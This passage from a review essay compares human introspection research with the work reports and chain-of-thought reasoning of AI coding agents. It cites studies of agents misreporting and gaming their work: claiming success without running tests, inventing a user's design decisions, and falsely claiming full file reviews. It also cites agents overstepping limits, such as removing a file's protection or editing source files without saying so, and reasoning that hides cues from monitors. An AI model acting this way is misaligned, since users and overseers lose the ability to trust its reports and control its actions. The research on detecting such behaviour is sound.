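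The interviewer asked people to think back to when they saw the two faces and describe what happened step by step. The interviewer asked how they had looked and decided, never why, and didn't bring up any feature of the faces. If someone said they had looked at the eyes first, the interviewer might ask whether they saw only the eyes or the whole face.

People detected 20 of 25 swaps (80%) after such an interview, compared with 16 of 48 (33%) without one. The lower rate is close to the 36% that Johansson and colleagues found among people with unlimited time to choose. The interview came at different points for different participants, so practice or growing suspicion is unlikely to explain the difference.

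It is less clear which part of the procedure helped. In the ordinary trials, people saw the wrong face almost at once, whereas in the guided trials they spent a long time recalling the original face before the wrong one could interfere with their memory. Describing the face from memory for a few minutes might have worked as well, but the experiment did not test this. The interviewer also knew which photographs were false and could have given unintentional cues, although the researchers checked the transcripts for hints about the faces.

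Detection rates also depend on when people spoke up. Even after the interview, they objected to only eight of the 25 swaps (32%) when they turned the photograph over. In another nine cases, they clearly and immediately identified the false photograph around the time the experimenter revealed the trick. Some of these people had probably noticed earlier and kept quiet, as in *Restoring sight*.

The guided interviews produced much fuller accounts, averaging 2,900 words instead of 208. People described actions, such as zooming in on the mouth or holding one face in mind while looking at the other, whereas people without guidance mostly listed features such as a smile. However, detecting a swap requires only remembering which face one chose, and a person can remember that correctly and still be wrong about why they chose it. The study shows that ordinary questions can miss things people are able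 to recall, but it had no independent record of how people decided, so it doesn't show that the detailed accounts were true.

### Accurate reports about what mattered

Testing the reasons themselves requires measuring what influenced each person. Morris, Carlson and colleagues did this in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025) by having each participant make 100 choices. In two of their studies, people chose between hypothetical homes that varied in nine ways, including size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third, they chose between real films and then had to watch the trailer for one of their choices. Each study had 300 participants.

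A common model of such choices gives each option a score:

value = (weight of size × size) + (weight of kitchen × kitchen quality) + …

The person then tends to choose the option with the higher score. If someone usually picks the larger home even when its kitchen is worse, size gets a large weight in the model. The researchers fitted these weights to each person's choices and compared them with the weights the person reported afterwards. This overcomes one of Smith and Miller's objections, because an influence can be measured separately for each person.

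The correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the participants in the home studies used only one attribute, so they could get a correlation close to 1 just by naming it. Excluding people who used only one attribute lowered the averages only slightly, to 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films.

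Most earlier studies of this kind found people less accurate. Morris and colleagues explain this partly by those studies' assumption that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them up. In their own study, only 40% of participants did so, while the others took shortcuts, such as deciding on the most important attribute alone. Fitting the wrong model to a person's choices gives the wrong weights, so an accurate report may look like an error.

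Self-reports aren't highly accurate in every setting. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* compared how important people said seven features of schools were with the weights implied by their choices between schools. The average correlation was only 0.39. Using the stated weights instead of the implied ones would have changed 16% of the 2,828 choices.

The two correlations measure different things, though. Morris and colleagues calculated one for each person across nine attributes, which shows whether people know what matters most to them. The school study calculated one for each attribute across people, which shows whether people who rate an attribute as more important also give it more weight. If nearly everyone cares most about the same two or three attributes, the first correlation can be high while the second is low. The average of 0.39 is therefore weaker evidence against self-knowledge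 than a direct comparison with 0.80 suggests.

A high correlation doesn't refute Nisbett and Wilson either, because their theory predicts accurate reports when people are given a short list of relevant attributes, as they were in the home and film studies. Comparing participants with observers is more informative. Morris and colleagues showed observers all of a participant's choices and paid them for correctly judging how that participant had decided. The participants were still more accurate about themselves. This exceeds Nisbett and Wilson's standard for awareness, which only requires people to be more accurate than observers who have a general description.

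However, the participants may have known before the experiment that they dislike traffic or care about a film's plot. Nisbett and Wilson grant that people have such private knowledge, and it could give participants an advantage over observers even if they have no access to how they choose. Questions about the method of choice test that access more directly, because few people already have an opinion on whether they add up attributes or take shortcuts. On those questions, participants were less accurate but still better than chance. Those whom the model classified as using a particular shortcut were about twice as likely to report it as those it didn't.

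## What agents say about their changes afterwards

People who explain a past choice have to rely on memory and on general beliefs about why people act. A coding agent can also display the diff before writing its final summary, and it usually still has most of the trajectory in its input. These records help it report correctly what it changed, but they help much less with explaining why it made those changes.

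### What changed and why

Suppose the agent in the running example ends with "I changed `parser.py` to accept an empty last field, because the parser expected a value after every comma." Anyone with the diff could check the first half of this sentence or write it themselves. Pham and Ghaleb had a model write commit messages from the diff alone. An accurate account of what changed may therefore show only that the agent can read a diff.

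The second half contains two claims. The first is a diagnosis of the program, which a developer can test by running the old parser on a line that ends in a comma. The second is that this diagnosis led the agent to make the edit. Testing this second claim requires evidence about the process that produced the edit.

Agents also have trouble judging which parts of their own code are necessary, even when they can see the diff. Goel and colleagues asked agents to audit their successful changes for code that the task didn't need. The agents found only 35.5% of the unneeded blocks, and about a third of the blocks they flagged were needed.

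### Descriptions that don't match the code

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests by five agents. They define message-code inconsistency as the degree to which the title and description diverge from the code changes, and they measure it with a similarity score from 0 to 1:

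similarity = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope score reflects whether the length of the description suits the amount of changed code. The file-type score reflects whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests, were among those changed. The task-type score reflects whether the description's wording fits the pull request's label, such as "bug fix". Pull requests with a similarity below 0.61 counted as highly inconsistent, and 406 (1.7%) fell below that threshold.

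The score is a rough guide because it doesn't check what the code does. On 600 pull requests that two people had labelled, 74% of those the score flagged were misaligned, and it missed 45% of the misaligned ones.

The researchers also sorted 432 partly or fully mismatched pull requests into eight types by hand. The most common type, at 45.4%, described changes that the agent hadn't made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained placeholder or boilerplate text.

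Project maintainers accepted 28.3% of the highly inconsistent pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the rest. The highly inconsistent ones that they accepted took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 hours for the others. But 234 of the 406 highly inconsistent pull requests came from GitHub Copilot, and maintainers accepted only 3.4% of those. For the other four agents, maintainers accepted about 62% of the highly inconsistent pull requests and 82% of the rest, a much smaller gap. Gong and colleagues still found that high inconsistency was associated with lower acceptance and slower merging after controlling for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change.

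Maintainers may have rejected some of these pull requests because there was nothing to merge, rather than because the description was misleading. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look out for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that some descriptions were plans the agent hadn't carried out. The figure for merge time is also less certain than it looks, since it comes from only 115 inconsistent pull requests. Among Copilot's merged pull requests, maintainers merged the inconsistent ones faster on average than the rest, though there were only eight of them.

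### Misreports that developers objected to

Many misreports occur during a session and never reach a pull request. Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 real sessions and recorded inaccurate self-reporting when an agent misstated the current state of its work, for example by claiming a success that hadn't happened, reporting an action it hadn't taken, or overstating how much it had covered. They didn't count forecasts that turned out wrong. In one session, a developer asked the agent to check item by item that a feature was complete, and the agent replied that all ten tasks were done. When the developer tried the feature, they got an error because a database column didn't exist.

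In three passes, GPT-5.4 extracted episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to the agent, discarded the 46% that the quoted evidence didn't support, and labelled each of the rest with one or more types. Two experts judged 93% of a sample of the remaining episodes to be genuine. The model's labels for the type of problem matched the experts' agreed labels in 84% of cases.

The overall share was 22.58%, but it was higher in episodes from command-line tools (26.66%) than in those from code editors (20.36%). The study can't detect a misreport that the developer believed or fixed without mentioning it.

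Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell. The shares of episodes involving faulty code, wrong diagnoses and unrequested work also fell, while the shares involving misreports and broken instructions rose. The share involving misreports can rise even when agents misreport their work less often. For example, if episodes fell from 100 to 60 per 1,000 messages, and misreports from 20 to 15, the share would rise from 20% to 25%.

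Command-line sessions, where misreports make up a larger share of episodes, also became more common in the later data. The share of misreports rose within each kind of session too, but neither increase was statistically significant, so the shift toward command-line sessions may explain much of the overall rise.

### Misreports that nobody had to notice

Researchers can also compare an agent's claims directly with the trajectory, without waiting for a complaint. Two teams did this with SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers chose to share. Part of Tang and colleagues' data also came from SWE-chat.

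One team examined 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and from its own use of coding agents. It had Claude Opus 5 list the agent's claims about its work, look for evidence for each in the transcript, and flag a session if the claims would have given a reasonable user too favourable a picture of the work. A misleading claim counted even if it was later corrected. A case was severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting an untested change into production. The team refined these rules by reading cases and having a second model argue against each severe verdict.

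By this method, 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions contained severe overselling. In one, the agent was supposed to interview the user about a design, but its question tool was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent made up a choice for each and saved the made-up choices in a file of the user's decisions.

The team warns against using its figures to compare models because each model appears in a different, non-random set of sessions. A model that developers use for long or difficult tasks may have more opportunities to oversell.

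Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, used a much broader standard. One researcher compared 435 work reports from SWE-chat with the records of the work, and another verified the annotations. Of the reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support. Yang and colleagues caution that this percentage describes their sample and isn't an estimate for all of SWE-chat.

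They also classified 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Most (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. Another 7.4% presented an unproven cause as established. For example, an agent working on an audio problem reported that one component "doesn't carry audio data", although an earlier assessment had only said this was possible and no test had isolated the component. Users probably notice a broken feature more easily than a doubtful explanation, so the true share of unproven causes may be higher.

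Even these explanations are claims about the program, not about why the agent chose an edit.

### Changes and actions that go unmentioned

A summary can be true and still leave out something the user needs to know. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) describes an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash whose task was only to test a function. It modified two of the project's source files to get around compatibility problems, ran the test, deleted its temporary test file and reported "tested successfully". The user would have learned about the changes to those two files only from the diff.

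Agents sometimes disclose unrequested edits. In one scenario in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, a simulated user continued real sessions by asking only "how" and "why" questions. Depending on the model, the agent changed files in 6 to 31 of 100 sessions, and in some of them it openly said so. In another scenario, an agent removed the protection from a locked file to edit it, and never told the user. An ordinary diff would show the edit but not the removal of the protection.

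Other actions leave no reliable trace in the files. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents in projects where a planted file took the place of a code module with the same name. In most of the runs in which the planted code executed, the agent's final report didn't mention the security problem. Thirteen reports did mention it, but in three of these the agent wrote that the code hadn't run, although independent logs recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions. Agents also sometimes deleted or overwrote the marker that the code had left behind, so the files at the end of a run didn't reliably show whether it had executed.

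Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured omissions across all of an agent's actions and found that final messages referred to about one action in eleven. Even an excellent summary would leave out most actions, including many file reads that are of little interest to users. Their method also matches each claim to at most one action, and the average report contained about four claims while the average session had about 65 tool calls. Reports covered about the same share of actions whether or not someone later had to correct the work.

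The same study found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log. This could mean that agents sometimes describe what they intended to do instead of what they did. But part of the pattern may come from the scoring, because a report can match the plan better than it matches the log only if the agent skipped or reordered planned steps.

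The clearest evidence on omissions concerns files that agents never opened. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five file-review tasks and asked them to describe the scope of their review. A file counted as covered if the agent saw even one line that appeared nowhere else. In 774 of the 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file. It falsely claimed to have reviewed everything in 52.8% of these runs, didn't disclose the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%.

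The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that covered every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed more (76.8%), but they had warned the user. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims.

### What a diff can expose

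A false statement conflicts with what happened, while an omission leaves out something the user needs to know. An overconfident statement is one the agent didn't have enough evidence for, even if it turns out to be true. The table applies these distinctions to possible summaries of the parser fix.

| Problem | Example | Can the diff expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| False statement about the code | The agent says it added a test, but the test file hasn't changed | Yes |
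| False statement about an action | It says the tests passed, but it never ran them | No |
| Omitted change | It doesn't mention its edit to `config.yml` | Yes |
| Omitted action | It doesn't mention that a command deleted records from a database | Usually not |
| Overconfidence | It says the parser now handles every input, after trying one | Only if the code visibly mishandles another input |
| Unfaithful reason | It gives a diagnosis that it worked out after the edit | No |

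The trajectory can expose most problems that the diff misses. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, describes a run where GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its program produced the required output in both development cases. The trajectory shows that the model had never run the final version. All nine unsupported reports in this part of the benchmark claimed completion, while the records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. An admission of failure may therefore need less checking than a claim of success, though the sample is small.

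A diff can also match the summary while the task remains undone. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user wanted updated hadn't changed.

### Why the rates can't be ranked

Misreports are much rarer in some settings. *AutoformBench* (2026) asks agents to write mathematics in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The agents' final reports on whether they had succeeded agreed with the grader in 2,959 of 2,969 cases, and the other ten were false claims of success. Agents probably report accurately here because they can check a proof first. The published misreport rates also measure very different things.

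| Source | Rate | Share of | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | 1.7% | Pull requests | A low similarity score |
| Tang and colleagues | 22.58% | Episodes in which a developer objected | A misreport of the agent's own work |
| Severe overselling analysis | 1.8% | SWE-chat sessions | A flagrant or consequential misleading claim |
| Yang and colleagues | 37.24% | Sampled work reports | At least one false or unsupported claim |
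| Smyth and colleagues | 80.4% | Reviews that missed a file | A false claim of full coverage, or no disclosure |
| *AutoformBench* | 0.3% | Final reports on proofs | A wrong report of success or failure |

The rates of 1.8% and 37.24% both come from SWE-chat, so the twentyfold difference mostly reflects what the researchers counted. Smyth and colleagues' 80.4% would have been 54.6% if they had divided by all runs instead of only the incomplete ones. Tang and colleagues' share would rise if agents wrote better code but misreported their work just as often, because developers would have fewer other objections.

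The measured rate of unsupported claims also depends on how strict the judge is. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusions from their rate because the model that judged the claims accepted too many of them. In a check of 99 claims, it accepted 66, but a human reader found support for only 29 of those 66. A stricter judge would have reported a much higher error rate.

A fair comparison of two agents must use the same tasks, judge and definition of a misreport. Smyth and colleagues come closest to this. Among incomplete reviews, 59.0% of Claude Opus 5's reports were misleading, compared with 96.2% of GPT-5.6-luna's. But each model ran in its own company's harness, which may explain some of the difference.

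## What thinking aloud reveals, and how far a model's reasoning text resembles it

A person's account of a past choice and an agent's final summary are both reports made after the fact. Psychologists avoid some of the problems with such reports by asking people to think aloud as they work. A coding agent's chain of thought resembles a think-aloud record but plays a different role in the work.

### Reporting what passes through attention

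Ericsson and Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can report only information they have attended to. In their account, people hold this information in short-term memory while they attend to it, and saying it aloud then takes little extra effort. Short-term memory has room for about four familiar items. Some of the information also enters long-term memory, but people may later fail to retrieve it or confuse it with something similar. Ericsson and Simon later expanded this account into a book, *Protocol Analysis* (1984, revised in 1993).

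Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, recommend warming participants up with a sum such as 24 × 36. Someone doing it mentally might say "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four", "let's see" and "seven twenty". These fragments follow the calculation closely. Four sixes are 24, so the person carries the 2. Four threes plus 2 is 14, so 4 × 36 is 144. Then 20 × 36 is 720, and the total is 864. Nobody reports how they knew that four sixes are 24, because they recalled it in one step. Practice can make whole procedures just as hard to report. Ericsson and Simon compare a practised skill to a compiled program, which runs faster but doesn't show its intermediate steps.

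They distinguish three levels of verbalisation, according to how much work comes between attending to something and saying it.

| Level | What the person does | Example with 24 × 36 | Predicted effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says words that are already in mind | "Carry the 2" | None |
| 2 | Puts something non-verbal into words | Describes a mental image of 720 written under 144 | May slow it down |
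| 3 | Selects, infers or explains | Says why they multiplied by the 4 first | May change how they do it |

Only the first two levels count as thinking aloud. Most people doing the sum aren't thinking about why they started with the 4, so to explain that choice they have to stop and work out a reason. When Bobadilla and colleagues' harness requires the agent to give a reason for a tool call, that is a Level 3 request, even though the agent answers during the task.

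Transcripts of people thinking aloud have gaps. Ericsson and Simon report that people tend to fall silent when a task becomes very demanding. They cite the psychologist Karl Duncker's warning that a transcript is fairly reliable for what it contains but not for what it omits.

What people do say usually matches what they do. In one experiment, people sorted cards into two piles and stated the rule they were using. They put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Two researchers ran this experiment to repeat a 1962 study by others that had seemed to show a gap between statement and action. When correct sorting was rewarded in the 1962 study, participants placed 71.8% of the cards correctly but stated a correct or closely related rule on only 48.4% of trials. Someone who doesn't know the rule will still choose the right pile half the time, so a score of 71.8%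 implies that people knew the answer for only about 43.6% of the cards. As in the poker study, most of the apparent gap came from the scoring.

Transcripts can also add information missing from behaviour alone. *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (2026) reports that an automated search for models of human thinking found models that predicted better when it used think-aloud transcripts as well as behaviour.

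### The reply to Nisbett and Wilson

The same account predicts that people will do badly on most of Nisbett and Wilson's questions. Ericsson and Simon point out that participants could often give a plausible answer without recalling anything. Some questions were about information that was never in anyone's memory, such as how readers of the Updike story would have reacted to a version they hadn't read. Other questions came too late. People can lose the contents of short-term memory within seconds of turning to something else, so after even a short delay they may have to search long-term memory, and guessing is easier.

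Ericsson and Simon also point to a neglected result in Maier's two-cord experiment. The people who remembered the solution arriving in a single step didn't mention the swinging cord, but everyone who described more than one step did. The first group may have attended to the cord too briefly to remember it.

Nisbett and Wilson agree with Ericsson and Simon more than their conclusions suggest. Nisbett and Wilson grant that people have private knowledge of things such as what they are attending to, which is roughly what Ericsson and Simon expect short-term memory to contain. Both pairs also think that people often have to infer the causes of their behaviour. Ericsson and Simon's reply shows that participants' errors fit their theory, but not that better questions would have produced true reasons. They acknowledge that the experiments provide little evidence of what participants attended to.

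### Whether thinking aloud changes the thinking

If talking changes how people do a task, even an accurate transcript won't show how they would have done it silently. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) reports that Fox, Ericsson and Best combined 94 studies in 2011 and found that simply thinking aloud had no effect on performance, but that asking people for more, such as explanations of their thoughts, improved it.

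In a 1962 study that Ericsson and Simon describe, people worked on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which they move a stack of disks between pegs. Those who had to give a reason for each move needed fewer moves and did better on a harder version afterwards. A later experiment with the same puzzle found the same reduction in moves when people thought of reasons without saying them, so the benefit probably came from thinking of a reason rather than from speaking.

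Thinking aloud can help on some tasks and hurt on others even when its average effect is zero. In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) had 24 students do four kinds of task. Thinking aloud raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when students chose the better of two gambles and lowered it by 14 points when they added three three-digit numbers mentally. Averaged over all four tasks, it made no significant difference. The 20- and 14-point figures each come from only six students per condition, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Ericsson and Simon's theory can explain the loss, because talking may interfere with remembering partial sums, but it doesn't predict the gain. Double and Birney describe another exception, in which thinking aloud raised older adults' scores on a test of visual patterns by an average of 11 IQ points.

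Russo and colleagues conclude that researchers should check for such effects on each task rather than rely on theory. Researchers who ask coding agents for reasons should do the same.

### How a chain of thought differs

When people think aloud as Ericsson and Simon recommend, their speech is meant to be a by-product that doesn't change their thinking. A model generates text in small pieces called tokens, and each token becomes part of the input for the ones after it. If the model writes that 4 × 36 is 144, that number is in its input when it adds 720. A chain of thought is therefore more like working on paper than like talking while doing mental arithmetic.

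A chain of thought is highly reactive by the standards of the human research, because writing it often improves the model's performance, which is partly why developers use it. That may make the text more informative than a person's speech, since the model's answer may depend on intermediate results written there. But the text may also be a poor guide to what the same model does when it answers without writing out its reasoning.

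Training also shapes the text. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) compared 630 remarks by ten students solving chemistry problems with text from GPT-4.1, which they had told to think aloud like a novice. The model wrote much more, and its remarks followed more smoothly from one another. In one case, a student said only "Two atoms", while the model produced a multi-step solution. The researchers suggest that models learn from experts' polished solutions and lack the memory limits that break up human speech. Because GPT-4.1 was imitating a student, this is weak evidence about the text models write for their own use.

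Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, recorded the full chain of thought in 400 runs by four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. Only 18.5% of the text consisted of claims about the task that someone could check against the code, the task description or the documentation. The rest included plans for edits, navigation and notes on progress. Each run still contained 191 checkable claims on average, of which at least 9.6%, or about 18, were false. Claims about the existing code were false more often (13.5%) than claims about the requirements (5.5%).

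A false claim about the code can still accurately reflect the belief the model acted on. In the running example, the agent might edit `parser.py` because it wrongly believes the parser expects a value after every comma. Wang and colleagues traced two-thirds of the incorrect patches to false claims in the reasoning, and correcting such a claim usually led the agent to fix the defect.

### Missing and hidden reasoning

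Some of a model's computation doesn't appear in its reasoning text. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that works out the longest side of a triangle as 16, when it should be 13, and then uses 13 in the next step without comment. People thinking aloud rarely correct their slips either, but a slip of the tongue need not affect the calculation. The model had the wrong number in its input and still used the right one, so it must have obtained the right number in some way that the text doesn't show.

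Barez and colleagues also describe research on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Inside the model, researchers found a shortcut based on memorised patterns for numbers near 36 and 60, working alongside more ordinary addition. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying, and left out the shortcut. Barez and colleagues count this as an unfaithful chain of thought, but it more closely resembles the answers that Nisbett and Wilson collected, because the model was explaining itself after the fact and gave the standard textbook method.

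Users often can't read a model's full reasoning text. Wang and colleagues used open-weight models because commercial models typically don't expose it, but their results may not apply to the commercial agents most developers use. If the log shows only a summary, as in Codex, and the summary doesn't mention why the agent changed `config.yml`, the reader can't tell whether the model never wrote a reason or the summary left it out. A summary also selects and rewords the original text, so it isn't equivalent to a think-aloud transcript even if the original was.

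### The argument from task difficulty

A model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. On an easy question, it may settle on an answer before it writes any reasoning, and the text may then be a justification for that answer. On a hard enough task, it has to write down intermediate results and build on them, so readers should be able to see at least part of how it reached its answer.

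*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) attributes this argument to Emmons and colleagues (2025). It could explain some of the best-known failures, because a model can copy a suggested answer without any reasoning. In one set of tests that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers slipped a suggested answer into the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. When Emmons and colleagues tested tasks that did require reasoning text, readers of the text could detect what they were looking for almost perfectly.

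Bürger and colleagues object that a model may need the text to solve a task without needing it for every influence on the answer. They tested this by giving models difficult classification problems, such as diagnosing one of ten thyroid conditions from a patient's records. They counted the reasoning text as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct answer without it. Then they removed one fact from the prompt and measured how much less often the model was right:

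minimum share influenced = (accuracy with the fact − accuracy without it) / accuracy with the fact

Suppose a model is right 50% of the time when the prompt includes the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't. Sex must then have influenced at least 10/50, or 20%, of the correct answers. If the reasoning uses the patient's sex in only 2% of the correct answers, it leaves out at least nine-tenths of the cases in which sex mattered.

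The real results for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, were similar. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the model's correct thyroid diagnoses, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The reasoning text almost never cited either as a reason, although the model couldn't have reached these diagnoses without writing such text.

The patient's sex and the thyroxine entry influenced the answer mostly through the reasoning text, which changed in response to each fact without stating its role. To test whether the model used a fact only when choosing its answer, the researchers took reasoning that the model had written without the fact, added the fact to the prompt, and recalculated only the answer. This produced just 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry.

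This is good evidence against the simple version of the argument, but a narrower version may still hold. Bürger and colleagues expect an influence to become visible if the model has to spend many consecutive steps on it, as it probably did in the tests by Emmons and colleagues. They note that even then, a model could in principle write words unrelated to what it is working on. Their own experiments used harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently. They also hold that the reasoning should mention any fact with a large enough effect, which is debatable when the fact only slightly affects many small steps.

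If the narrower argument is right, a coding agent's reasoning text should be most informative about long chains of work, such as tracing a bug through several files, and less informative about why the agent chose one acceptable fix over another. If the bug in `parser.py` is easy to recognise, the agent may not need reasoning text to choose the edit. An agent can also keep intermediate results in files and command output, so it needs to write less in its reasoning.

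Cheating may be easier to detect. Bürger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which monitors that read the chain of thought reliably caught the leading models of the time cheating on coding tasks. But that study didn't establish whether the models could have cheated without writing out their reasoning.

### What engineers get from the text

Even an informative chain of thought is of little use if nobody reads it. For *Useful but Unwieldy*, Catalan, Dizon and colleagues (2026) surveyed 36 software engineers and students and interviewed four of them. Each participant read an example of the reasoning that Cline, a coding agent, showed while planning a task. Many valued seeing the reasoning but also found it too long, repetitive or full of unfamiliar terms, and one described the agent as "talking to itself".

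Ericsson and Simon would consider that a good sign in a person. They want participants to focus on the task and not explain themselves to a listener, because explaining can change the thinking. Catalan and colleagues propose showing engineers a short summary first, with the full reasoning available on demand. This would make the text easier to use, but a reader who stopped at the summary would get a selective account.

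The length of the reasoning text is an obstacle. In the runs that Wang and colleagues collected, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote about 12,000 tokens of reasoning per task, and the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote about 46,000.

Some of the engineers whom Catalan and colleagues interviewed said they read the reasoning mainly when the output was wrong. This saves time, but they will rarely notice when a correct-looking patch is based on a mistaken belief. They can also easily blame the wrong statement for a failure. Wang and colleagues found false claims in 96.7% of the successful runs, and in the failed runs they could link only about one false claim in 26 to a defect in the patch. An engineer who searches the reasoning after a failure will almost always find a mistake, but usually not the one that caused the failure.

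## Whether the stated reasoning shapes the edit

An engineer can't tell from the log alone whether an agent relied on a particular statement in its reasoning. This applies to false statements, correct diagnoses, and even plans that match the diff exactly. To find out, researchers have to change the statement, or something before it, and see whether the agent's action changes too.

### Three routes to the same match

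In the running example, the agent's diagnosis may have influenced its edit to `parser.py`, because the diagnosis was in the model's input when it wrote the edit. The model may instead have settled on the fix while reading the bug report, and that decision then produced both the diagnosis and the edit. Or the task may have made both obvious, in which case they would match even if two different models had written them.

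| Test | If the statement steers the edit | If an earlier decision produces both | If the task makes both obvious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the statement | The edit may change | Same edit | Same edit |
| Put a mistake in the diagnosis | The edit reflects the mistake | Same edit | Same edit |
| Replace the plan with one for a different edit | The edit follows the new plan | Same edit | Same edit |
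| Repeat the task many times | Edits vary with the statements | Edits vary with the statements | Edits don't vary with the statements |

Changing an agent's stated intention can show that the statement affects the edit, but it can't show whether the agent had already decided on the edit or the task made the edit obvious. Repeated runs of the same task can separate these two explanations. If the edit varies with the statement across runs, the unchanged task can't explain that variation. More than one of these influences can also operate in the same run. For example, an agent might choose which file to edit as soon as it reads the bug report, then rely on its written reasoning for the details.

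The order of writing rules out some possibilities. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) contrasts two ways for a model to produce reasoning and a decision. In simplified form, with t for the task, r for the reasoning and d for the decision, they are:

- think, then act: p(r | t) × p(d | t, r)
- decide, then explain: p(d | t) × p(r | t, d)

A model's stated reasoning can influence a decision only if the model writes it before deciding, and even then it might not. A commit message written after the edits it describes, for example, can't have influenced them.

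Many stated edit locations probably match the actual ones because the task makes the location obvious. According to *Coherence Collapse* (2026), coding agents that solved a task converged on the same function 93.7% of the time. Some of that agreement comes from looking only at successful agents, since a correct fix often has to go in a particular place.

### Planted cues

Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested language models much as Nisbett and Wilson had tested people. They gave a model worked examples that biased it toward a particular answer. The model's answer followed the bias, but its reasoning justified the answer in other ways and didn't mention the examples. In the tests by Chen and colleagues (2025) mentioned earlier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 usually didn't acknowledge that an answer had been suggested.

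Because the researchers control the cue, they can measure its effect by comparing answers with and without it. If the cue changes the answer but the reasoning doesn't mention it, the stated reasons are incomplete. The reasoning may still have influenced the answer, though, because a cue can change what the model writes, and that text can then determine the answer. This mostly happened with the thyroid diagnoses that Bürger and colleagues studied. Planted cues therefore don't test whether the text has any influence.

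Newer tests put the cue where an agent would likely find it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. The models answered contested questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Each prompt contained evidence of the user's leanings, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Some of it was a plain summary, and some was raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

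The researchers counted how often an answer matched the preference while the reasoning didn't state a decision to tailor it:

unstated adoption = share of answers that match × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision)

If half of the answers match the preference and the reasoning mentions tailoring in 60% of those, the rate of unstated adoption is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. All 15 models mentioned tailoring less often when the evidence came from a tool result than when the same wording came from a user message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this gap by at most 7 points. Models also mentioned tailoring less often when they had to infer the preference.

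This is a concern for coding agents because they get most of their information from tools, and a comment in a file may influence an edit without appearing in the reasoning. But some of the answers that matched the planted preference without mentioning it may have matched by coincidence. Each question had only two sides, and just 43% to 58% of answers matched the preference across the conditions. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding cases where the model took a firm position without any cue, but a model that takes a side for reasons unrelated to the cue will still sometimes agree with the user.

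### Truncated, corrupted and deleted reasoning

To test whether the stated reasoning itself matters, researchers have to alter it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions, cut its reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.

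The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning and let it continue. In one problem, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. We would expect this if the answer depends on the written reasoning.

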